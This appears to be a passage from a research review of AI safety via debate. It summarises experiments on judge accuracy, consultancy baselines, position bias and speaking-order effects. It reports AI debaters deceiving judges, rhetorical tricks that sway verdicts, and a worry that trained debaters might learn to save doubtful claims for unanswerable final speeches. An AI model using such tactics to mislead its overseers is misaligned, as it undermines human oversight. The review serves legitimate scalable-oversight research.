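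Buhl and colleagues don't know how low the limit has to be, and expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest requirements to meet. Researchers can measure errors in fields such as mathematics, where they can check the answers, but the results may not carry over to other fields. Where they can't check the answers, they can look for known biases but may miss others. Buhl and colleagues expect less moral and emotional bias in AI research than elsewhere, though people will still make reasoning errors. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong.

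The sketch has other gaps, even setting aside questions of value. Buhl and colleagues offer no evidence that questions in AI research are stable. They also worry that a researcher's sense of which projects are promising, which comes from experience, may be as hard to defend step by step as the behaviour of the slinky. Prover-estimator debate doesn't penalise a debater for using a term differently in different subclaims, so the ambiguity that cross-examination was designed to expose could return. Buhl and colleagues hope a future protocol can combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

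It may also be hard to keep values out of the questions being debated. In the sketch, a second copy of the system helps staff prioritise research, and whether to make a model safer or faster depends partly on what people care about. Kovařík and Carey give the example of debating which of two immigration policies is better for society. The safety case gives a developer no reason to trust a verdict on that question, because judges who agree on every fact could still disagree about the answer.

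## Experiments by type of debated question

Most debate experiments have used questions with known answers. These include hidden-text questions, closed questions in fields such as mathematics and programming, and factual claims that the judge knows little about or already has a view on. Most of the debaters were either people or models prompted to debate but not trained to win. The experiments therefore measure how much a debate helps a judge, and are weaker evidence about what a model would learn if developers rewarded it for winning.

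### Hidden-text questions

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. A question counts as hard if most readers with 45 seconds to look at the text got it wrong and every reader with unlimited time got it right. The debaters usually argue over the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) ran early experiments of this kind, with people as both debaters and judges. The debates lasted one turn in *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and two turns in a follow-up. Kenton and colleagues (2024) report that neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

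A year later, Michael and colleagues found that judges were right more often in debates (84% of 154) than in consultancies (74% of 96). If the two formats were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A few of the official answers were debatable, so the best score anyone could expect was about 92.5%.

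Michael and colleagues did not test direct answering, but in 91% of cases the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%, so unaided accuracy would have been close to 50%. The comparison with consultancy is less reliable because they introduced consultancy about four months after the debates began, and the group of participants changed in the meantime.

With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, the difference in judge accuracy between debate and consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor debater, providing only about a third as much new quoted text per round as people did. When defending the wrong answer, human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 13%. Judges did worse, at 74%, when the GPT-4 consultant defended the correct answer. Consultancy did well here partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving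 people, which developers can't count on with more capable models.

Much of the judges' effort also appears to have been wasted. Under the logarithmic rule, a judge who put 50% on each answer and stopped immediately would score −1. Including the penalty for extra rounds, judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions.

Khan and colleagues then found that judges were more accurate after debates between models. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. When GPT-4-Turbo was also the judge, it was right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% unaided. A judge with the whole story reached 92.5%. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% unaided. The human figures come from 953 verdicts by 21 people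 across the formats.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain why GPT-4-Turbo helped judges and GPT-4 did not. Khan and colleagues used a later model, tuned the prompts for persuasiveness and selected the best drafts. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have done enough to get GPT-4 to argue well. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. With consultants, judges became less accurate as persuasiveness increased, because selecting for it improved the arguments for wrong answers more than those for correct ones.

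In both experiments, judges often went wrong because the honest debater argued badly. Michael and colleagues attribute 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates at least partly to an honest debater who failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues found that the most common cause of error was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually with poorly chosen quotes. Better debaters could avoid these mistakes, but they might also find tricks for defending wrong answers that nobody tried in these experiments.

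Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested whether the result holds beyond QuALITY. They added BoolQ, which has short articles, and a version of GPQA's very difficult science questions in which the hidden text explains the answer. They used 128 questions from each set. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debate beat both consultancy and direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, which did no better with a debate than unaided.

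Every judge, including some much weaker than the debaters, did best when it could read the text itself. If a text is short enough for the judge to read, a developer would do better to give the judge the text than to hold a debate about it.

### Closed questions

Kenton and colleagues also ran debates on closed questions. Five sets of 128 questions covered mathematics, logic, college subjects, difficult science and questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. A sixth set used college-level questions with images. Debate beat consultancy in all of them, but for the five text-only sets the comparison with direct answering depended on the judge:

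- Gemma 7B was less accurate after a debate than unaided.
- GPT-3.5 was more accurate after a debate (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, was less accurate after a debate.

On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, the difference was not significant either.

The one gain is weak evidence that debate helps, because even if debate made no difference to any of the four judges, four independent tests would still have a 19% chance of producing at least one result below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. They conclude that debate brought a small benefit or none.

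Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the judges' training was partly responsible. Developers train and test models on answering questions directly, whereas judging a debate is an unfamiliar task. Asking the judges to reason step by step before their verdict tended to make them less accurate. They think weak judges may have relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters.

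Elasky and colleagues returned to closed questions in May 2026 with newer models and harder problems. They used 976 programming problems with automatic tests and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The same model played proposer and critic, and a weaker judge decided whether the proposer's solution was correct. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone, debated itself, and Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5%, judged.

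Their baseline was open consultancy, with no critic. They report macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores. The F1 score for correct solutions is high only if the judge approves most of them and most of the solutions it approves are correct. The score for incorrect solutions works the same way with rejections. A judge that approved everything when 80 of 100 solutions were correct would get a macro-F1 of only 44%, because its F1 score for incorrect solutions would be zero.

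Debate helped in three of the five pairings. Elasky and colleagues also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself:

| Debater and judge | Questions | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge did its own checking in consultancy | Judge did its own checking in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
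| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant | 67% | 53% |

They conclude that debate helps when the critic is better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge that sees only the problem and the solution, and when the judge checks the critic's claims instead of trusting and summarising them. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the unaided judge, and in the last pairing it was only 0.7 points better, so neither judge had much to gain.

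The two conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from five pairings. Both held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the data can't show whether either alone would be enough. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that general ability might explain part of the pattern.

Their finding that good judges check the arguments themselves seems to conflict with the earlier finding that step-by-step reasoning made judges worse. This may be because the newer judges reason well enough for their own checks to be useful. A judge that gets half its calculations wrong may be better off trusting the debaters, but then it can't catch them lying.

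Much of the gain came from judges rejecting more incorrect solutions. In the successful pairings, they approved incorrect solutions 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critic gave them something concrete to check, such as an input on which the program fails. Wrong approvals are the worse error in training because they reward flawed reasoning, whereas a wrong rejection only withholds a reward. Opus 4.5, however, had been too strict before it saw any arguments, so its verdicts changed mostly by accepting more correct solutions.

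### Factual claims with no hidden text

People often have an opinion about a factual claim before they hear any arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and sorted human and model judges into mainstream and sceptical groups by their initial beliefs. According to Carro and colleagues (2026), debate did better than consultancy, and model judges with an assigned persona were more accurate than both people and models without a persona.

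Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, on which people should hold weaker views. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten topics, such as nuclear fusion, black hole images and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and later concluded such flights weren't viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. One debater pointed out that Concorde had entered service in 1976, and the other replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

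The 92 people who judged a single debate were right 41.3% of the time before reading it and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028, adjusted for multiple comparisons). Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. In a separate group of 80, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, which is not a significant change. Sixteen switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy still raised average confidence from 57% to 73%, more than debate did.

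The gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. Two more groups read a debate and gave a verdict before a group discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 in the other. Neither change was significant after adjustment. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, or about ten points. The group with the largest gain also happened to start with the lowest accuracy.

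Initial beliefs still mattered a lot. In the group of 92, people who held a false belief, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, were right 20% of the time before the debate and 44% after. They gained more than people with the correct general belief, who went from 62% to 70%, but were still wrong more often than right. A debate may need to be more convincing to overcome a false belief than to settle a question about a fictional story that the judge knows nothing about.

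Combining verdicts improved accuracy somewhat. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate afterwards made the judges more confident but no more accurate.

Model judges produced mixed results. The table gives accuracy before and after the debate for judges with no assigned belief:

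| Judge | Before | After | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, refers to changes in accuracy, not to who judged better. All but the smallest model in this table were far more accurate than people after a debate, mainly because the models already knew most of the answers.

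To test whether debate could correct a model that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues wrote a true or false general belief into the judge's instructions. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The judge had instructions to answer from the assigned perspective and also to change its mind if it heard strong enough reasons. Some judges may have given more weight to the first instruction, so these results are weaker evidence about persuasion than results from people with real beliefs.

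Debates about moral or political questions can change minds too, but Carro and colleagues point out that a change of mind would not necessarily mean better judgement. Michael and colleagues warn that their own results may not carry over to ethical, political or otherwise ideologically charged questions.

### The results side by side

The table brings the main comparisons together. An arrow leads from accuracy without a debate to accuracy with one, unless the cell says otherwise.

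| Debated questions | Work and debaters | Judges | Sample | Debate against direct answering | Debate against consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-text | Michael and colleagues: people | People | 154 debates, 96 consultancies | Not tested | 74% → 84% |
| Hidden-text | Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 | People | 87 debates, 76 consultancies | Not tested | 80% → 78% |
| Hidden-text | Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | Sets of 400 and 153 questions | 48% → 76% | 54% → 76% |
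| Hidden-text | Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo | People | 953 verdicts in all formats | 60% → 88% | 78% → 88% |
| Hidden-text | Kenton and colleagues, 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Four models | 3 sets of 128 questions | Better for three judges, no gain for one | Better |
| Closed, text only | Kenton and colleagues, 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Four models | 5 sets of 128 questions | Better for one judge, worse for two, unclear for one | Better |
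| Closed, with images | Kenton and colleagues, 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 128 questions | No significant difference | Better |
| Closed: code and puzzles | Elasky and colleagues: five models | Five weaker models | 976 problems, 120 puzzles | Not comparable, as the judge assesses a given solution | Up 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 in three pairings, no change in two |
| Little-known facts | Carro and colleagues, 2026: Claude Opus 4.5 | People | 92 in debate, 80 in consultancy | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | Consultancy: 51.3% before, 48.8% after |
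| Little-known facts | Carro and colleagues, 2026: Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | About 190 verdicts per format | 85.3% before, 78.9% after | Consultancy: 84.4% before, 76.6% after |

### The question type or what the judge lacks

Debate has helped most on hidden-text questions, where the judge can't see the text. The judge starts with almost nothing, so any accurate quote is useful. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments the advantage of debate shrank when the judge could also see the text. The questions were of the same kind, so the smaller advantage came from what the judge could see rather than from the type of question.

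Carro and colleagues explain their own results similarly, suggesting that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change a belief. The GPT-4-Turbo judge in the hidden-text experiments could not see the story and answered correctly about half the time. Most of the models that judged claims about science already had the facts, and those assigned a false belief had a reason to resist those facts.

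Debate also helped with code and puzzles, where the judge could see the entire problem, so missing information cannot be the whole explanation. In those cases, the judge could not find the error alone but could use a critic's help. Elasky and colleagues proposed a condition that covers both cases. The debaters must know something the judge does not or be able to do something the judge cannot, and the judge must be able to use that advantage. Hiding a text from the judge guarantees that the debaters have an advantage, but with closed questions, it depends on which models the experimenter pairs.

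The condition also fits the earlier failures reasonably well. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, the debaters had no advantage over the judge. Gemma 7B judged much stronger debaters but may have been unable to follow them. This interpretation was made after the fact, because Kenton and colleagues did not measure how well their debaters or judges could classify answers the way Elasky and colleagues did. The later experiment also let the critic agree with the proposer, which the debaters in the 2024 experiment could not do.

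How much a debate seems to help also depends on how many errors there are to correct. On the claims about science, GPT-5.2 gained 5.6 points and the 92 people gained 16.3. But GPT-5.2 had only 15% of its answers left to correct, and debate removed about 37% of its errors, compared with 28% for the people. In the hidden-text debates with GPT-4-Turbo, debate removed 54% of the model judge's errors and 70% of the people's. Measured by the share of errors removed, debate still helps much more with hidden texts than with factual claims, but on factual claims it helps the best model judge more than it helps people.

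The quality of the evidence may explain part of the remaining gap. Judges of the stories could rely on verified quotes, but people who read about Concorde couldn't check whether the debaters' evidence existed, so they had to decide which debater sounded more credible. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the debaters, the length of the arguments and the judges' initial beliefs, so the effect of verified quotes alone is not yet known.

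### Whether consultancy is too weak a comparison

In the 2024 experiments, debate beat consultancy on closed questions but was usually no better than direct answering. In those cases, debate did better than consultancy mostly because a bad consultant can make the judge less accurate. A format can therefore beat consultancy without adding to what the judge already knows.

The gap between debate and consultancy also depends on how well the consultant lies. With human judges and GPT-4-Turbo, debate was 10 points better than consultancy and 28 points better than direct answering. With a model judge, debate was also 28 points better than direct answering, but it was 22 points better than consultancy because the consultant misled the model more often. Comparing debate only with consultancy would therefore make it look about twice as useful to the model as to the people.

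Debate has less of an advantage over open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses its own side. Kenton and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen the correct answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the questions with images, so a judge who always trusted it would have been right equally often. On hidden-text questions, where debate had looked most useful, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate.

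Judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice when a second debater attacked it, but they also rejected more correct ones, a difference that overall accuracy doesn't show. In an invented example, an adviser is right about 84 of 100 questions. With the adviser alone, the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. In a debate, the judge accepts 88% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones. Accuracy is about 81% in both cases, but the number of wrong answers the judge accepts falls from about 14 to nine, while the number of correct answers it rejects rises from about four to ten. Two formats with the same accuracy can therefore give a model in training very different rewards.

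The results on code and puzzles are more favourable to debate because they hold under this stricter comparison. The consultant always defended its own solution, and a critic still improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings. Elasky and colleagues tried two independent consultants on the programming problems, but the judge still did better with a critic. They had not yet run the same check on the puzzles, where two of the three gains occurred.

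## Experiments on speaking order with model and human judges

Experiments on speaking order may change the order in which debaters write their arguments, the order in which the judge reads them, or both. Their results can't be compared without knowing which of these each experiment changed.

### Simultaneous and sequential turns compared

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran their debates with both sequential and simultaneous turns and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. They concluded that having the last word, as Bob does in sequential debates, was unimportant. For this comparison, the debaters wrote each argument once, whereas in the main runs they drafted four versions and submitted the most persuasive. Alice's arguments appeared above Bob's in both formats, so only the writing order changed.

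*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) also found no significant difference. It used 100 school mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by a model. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, which had a calculator in some runs. The judge, the weaker GPT-4o-mini, had no calculator.

They measure how much better a debater does when defending the right answer than when defending the wrong one. Let *p* be the probability that the judge gives to a debater's answer when that answer is right, and *q* the probability when it is wrong. Under their scoring rule, the score is 2 × (*p* − *q*), which ranges from −2 to 2. For example, if the judge gives 85% to an honest debater's answer and 15% to a dishonest one's, the score is 1.4.

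| Length of debate | Sequential turns | Simultaneous turns |
|---|---|---|
| Two turns | 1.387 | 1.383 |
| Four turns | 1.366 | 1.423 |

The largest difference, 0.057 with four turns, means that the judge gave the right answer about 1.4 percentage points more probability after simultaneous debates. The judge gave the right answer a probability of about 81% without any debate and about 86% with the best debate format. Since even the best format added only about five points, a large effect of turn order was unlikely to appear.

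### What the null results can show

Neither result rules out an advantage to writing second, because averaging over both speaking orders can hide it. Suppose the judge is right in 80% of simultaneous debates, and in sequential debates is right 90% of the time when the honest debater writes second and 70% when the honest debater writes first. If both orders are equally common, average accuracy in sequential debates is also 80%. In the image experiment by Irving and colleagues, the honest debater's win rate differed by 14 points between the two positions, and an average over both would have hidden this difference.

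The score that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use can also hide any benefit of speaking last. If the debater they are scoring always speaks last, that benefit raises both *p* and *q*, so it cancels out when they subtract one from the other.

A better test would compare Bob's win rate across the kinds of turn. Carro and colleagues reported a bias towards the second speaker in sequential debates, but that speaker's text also appeared second on the page.

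The samples are also too small to rule out modest differences. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions from each set, so at an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error for one set is about four percentage points.

Another reason for caution is that replies seem to have had little effect in these debates. Kenton and colleagues found no significant change in accuracy when they cut debates from three rounds to one. In a single simultaneous round, neither debater replies to the other. If judges do equally well without replies, giving Bob one more reply is unlikely to matter.

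Judges may have needed only the evidence to answer the hidden-text questions about stories. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' experiments, verified quotes alone appear to have helped judges more than quotes and arguments together. A debater can present good quotes in an opening statement without knowing what the opponent will write.

On closed questions, the judge sometimes failed to use the replies it had, and in those cases another reply would have been of little use. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic problems in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

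The debaters in both experiments followed prompts and had not been trained to win debates. Training might teach a debater to save a doubtful claim for the last speech, when nobody can answer it, but a model that debates once under instructions has no chance to learn this. Kenton and colleagues similarly suggest that rounds might matter more if training taught debaters to attack what their opponent had said in the previous round.

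Turn order is also less likely to matter when the questions are easy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that, in theory, extra turns help only with harder problems, so their result may reflect their choice of school mathematics. A judge can often check such a problem in a few steps, without the long series of replies that the prime count needed.

The two experiments suggest that in short debates between prompted models on fairly easy questions, a designer can probably choose either kind of turn without much effect on average accuracy. They don't show which kind would be safer for training.

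### Position bias in model judges

Reading order has a clearer effect on models. Like Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues found that model judges often favoured one position on the page. The bias was stronger in debates than in consultancy or direct answering. Order may matter more in a debate because the judge has more text to compare, with a long case from each side, but Kenton and colleagues did not test this explanation.

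Position bias can distort a measurement of accuracy. According to Kenton and colleagues, when Khan and colleagues judged each debate only once, the correct answer always came first. Suppose a judge would be right 75% of the time if order made no difference, but favors the first answer enough to shift accuracy by ten points in either direction. Measured accuracy would be 85% if the correct answer always came first and 65% if it always came second.

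Khan and colleagues' remedy, a second reading with the positions swapped, doubles the judging. For a single reading, Kenton and colleagues chose at random whether the correct answer came first or second. When they used two readings, they generated a new debate with the answers in the opposite order, so the second reading was of a different text.

The two readings did not significantly change average accuracy, but they slightly reduced its variance. The judges' average preference for one position also stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that randomising the positions is enough and requires half as many readings.

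That is sound advice for measuring how accurate a format is. With random positions, the correct answer comes first on about half of the questions, so the expected accuracy is the same as when every question appears in both orders. A second reading only removes some noise. The lack of a difference in average accuracy is therefore expected even from a judge with a very strong position bias.

A second reading with the order swapped can help more when a developer needs the answer to one particular question. Suppose a judge would put 60% on the right answer if order made no difference, but adds 15 points to whichever answer comes first. The judge then puts 75% on the right answer when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. With one reading in random order, the judge picks the wrong answer half the time. Averaging both readings gives 60%, so the judge picks the right answer every time.

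This requires the judge to give probabilities. If the judge only names a winner and the order changes its verdict, the two readings produce one vote for each side, and the developer doesn't learn which answer is right. Agreement between the readings doesn't prove that the chosen answer is right either, because a judge may prefer the wrong answer in both orders.

A human judge who has read a debate in one order can't read it fresh in the other. Testing both orders with people therefore takes at least two judges, and any disagreement between them may come from their own opinions instead of the order. This makes swapping the order cheaper and its results easier to interpret with model judges.

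### First speakers in group discussions

The order in which models write has a large effect when they discuss a question as a group. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one. The groups answered 798 multiple-choice questions. Their members wrote in a fixed order for four rounds, and a majority vote in the last round settled the answer, with no separate judge. Xu and colleagues repeated this with ten combinations of models.

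Xu and colleagues measured influence on questions where the strong and weak models gave different answers alone and the group then adopted one of the two. The group adopted the strong model's answer in 79.8% of these cases when that model wrote first and in 58.8% when it wrote last. Overall accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%. The models disagreed on only some of the questions, and the weaker model was sometimes right.

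A strong model that writes last has read two messages from weaker models before it states its own view, and it may give in to them. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that telling the strong model to be less agreeable restored 9.6 of the 21 points of influence it had lost by writing last and raised accuracy by 1.6 points. However, they always had the two weak models write one right after the other, so the strong model may have benefited from writing before the weaker majority rather than from being first as such.

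A debater who has to defend an assigned answer can't concede, so this effect should be absent from debates like those of Kenton and colleagues. It could matter in formats where the second debater is allowed to agree with the first. For example, an agreeable critic in the format of Elasky and colleagues might approve a wrong solution that it would have rejected if it had worked out its own answer first.

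Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which models formed their views independently, and the views placed later in the text had more influence on the outcome. That experiment changed the reading order but not the writing order. Writing early may help a participant shape what the others write, and appearing late may help persuade readers of the finished text.

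### Human judges and detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a large order effect in human judges. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate about a detective story they had not read. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a dinner party. One debater accuses Fiona, the thief, whose pointed heels leave marks in thick carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, an innocent guest in a baggy suit with large pockets.

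Each debate had six speeches. The two sides took turns describing the events, then making their accusations, and finally rebutting each other's case. Participants read the speeches in order and could give a verdict only after the last one. They received a small bonus for naming the culprit.

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether rhetorical tricks could sway a verdict. They had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal, using one of four methods:

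- repeatedly returning to an early point, so that the judge measures everything else against it
- adding further supporting material to make the case longer
- using technical or legal jargon
- arguing with a logical fallacy

On average, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right. No single method had a significant effect. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so less carefully selected rewrites might have a smaller effect.

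Speaking order made a bigger difference than rhetoric. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the 72 verdicts on debates that had not been rewritten, the figures were 75% and 32%. The first speaker won 61% of all debates and the true side won about 52%, so speaking order predicted the verdict better than the truth did.

### Speaking order or the choice of stories

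Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the speaking order fixed in each, which is a serious weakness. The true side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so any difference between the two pairs would look like an effect of order.

Liu and colleagues write that they avoided confounding by balancing the speaking order. Balancing ensured that the true side spoke first as often as second across the stories and that the rewriting was spread evenly over both positions, but it did not separate the effects of order from those of story. The regression they describe for this result has speaking order as its only predictor, so it does not account for some stories being harder than others.

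Liu and colleagues' appendices include figures that help show how serious the problem is. The stories come from a website whose readers vote on who is guilty after reading the full text. The table counts only the votes for the two suspects in the debate, the culprit and an innocent one, and gives the culprit's share. The human accuracy figures appear to cover only the 242 participants whose written explanations Liu and colleagues analysed.

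| Story | True side spoke | Culprit's share of website votes | People right after a debate | Models right after the debate without rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 84% | 72% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 53% | 66% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 58% | 29% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 86% | 51% | 5 of 6 |

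The story clearly affected people's accuracy, which differed by 22 points between the briefcase and trophy stories even though the true side spoke second in both. That gap is as large as the overall difference between speaking first and speaking second.

With only four stories, the pattern could also easily be luck. There are six ways to choose the two stories in which the true side speaks first. Even if order had no effect, one of those six choices would put the true side first in the two stories that people found easiest. Liu and colleagues report a less than 0.1% chance of such a pattern if order had no effect, but that figure treats each participant as independent evidence about order. More participants make the accuracy estimate for each story more precise, but the comparison of orders still uses only four stories.

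Going by the website votes, however, the stories where the true side spoke second were slightly easier, so people should have done slightly better on them. Each pair contains one easy story and one difficult one. The culprit's average share of the votes was about 68% in the stories where the true side spoke first and 72% in those where it spoke second.

On the four debates without rewriting, the six model judges were right in eight of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke second and in five of 12 when it spoke first. If the debates with the true side second had simply contained weaker arguments for the truth, the models should have struggled with them too. But the models may have had their own bias toward the second speaker, whom they chose in 15 of 24 verdicts. Four debates are also too few to establish how model judges behave in general.

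The debates may still have differed in ways the website votes don't reflect. A model selected a few reasons for and against each suspect, so a clue that solved the mystery for website readers might never have reached the judge. Participants mentioned physical evidence only three times across the briefcase and trophy debates. In the necklace debates, 29 of the 34 people who relied on such evidence were right, compared with four of the 16 who did not. The true side may therefore have had less concrete evidence to offer in the stories where it spoke second.

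An order effect in people is plausible, but its size is uncertain. A better test would use many more stories and hold each debate in both orders.

That test would be fairly easy to run, because the speeches depend very little on their order. Liu and colleagues told the debaters not to answer each other in their accusations, and for the rebuttals they gave each debater a prepared statement of the opposing claim instead of the opponent's actual words. The second speaker therefore knew little more than the first, so the result mostly concerns reading order. In a debate with sequential turns, the second speaker's extra reply might offset some of the first speaker's advantage.

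### Order of presentation at trial

Courts face the same problem, since one side has to present its case first. In *Order of Presentation at Trial* (1972), Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli reported that the side heard second had the advantage in simulated trials, which is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. Liu and colleagues also cite legal research suggesting that an early hypothesis can dominate a judgment even when later evidence should change it. Research on trials therefore gives no simple rule about which position is better.

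The difference in format may explain part of the disagreement. In a trial, each side usually presents its evidence in one long block, so the second case is fresher when the verdict is due. In the detective debates, the sides alternated, and the first speaker's rebuttal came just before the final speech, so the second speaker benefited much less from having spoken more recently.

The first speaker in the detective debates also introduced the case to a judge who knew nothing about it. Liu and colleagues had each side open with facts that favoured its own position. A judge who first learns about the colonel's pockets may look for a thief who could hide a necklace, and pay less attention to the carpet when it comes up later. In hidden-text debates generally, the judge first learns about the text from the first speaker. With a closed question, the judge can form a view of the problem before reading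 either side, which might weaken the first speaker's influence, but neither experiment tested this.

### What balanced positions repair

If speaking order affects verdicts, a designer can have each side speak first in half of the debates. This keeps the order from favoring one side overall, but individual verdicts can still be wrong. In the detective debates, the true side spoke first in half of the stories, so the first speaker's advantage did not inflate the overall accuracy of 52%. But 59% of the people who read the true side second chose the innocent suspect.

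A balanced panel of judges has the same limitation. Suppose ten people judge a debate, five in each order, with the average accuracies of 63% and 41%. On average, the true side gets 5.2 of the ten votes. Neither side now benefits from its position, but the panel is hardly more reliable than a coin toss. A panel helps much more if its members are usually right and order only sways them in close cases.

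Balancing the speaking order in training gives honest and dishonest debaters the better position equally often. If honesty wins 52% of debates, it earns slightly more reward than lying. But the developer would have to run about 2,400 debates to estimate that win rate to within two percentage points, and many of the rewards would go to a debater who was wrong but had the better position.

Alternating who writes second has the same limitation for writing order, because one debater still has the last word in each sequential debate. Simultaneous turns let a designer correct for both kinds of order within one debate. This is a practical reason to prefer them, even though the direct comparisons found no difference in accuracy.

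In the detective experiment, people who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half of the time, which gives developers little reason to keep only the verdicts that judges are sure about. Liu and colleagues suggest making judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, as some researchers have proposed for judges in court. They have not yet tested whether such a checklist would make people less sensitive to order.
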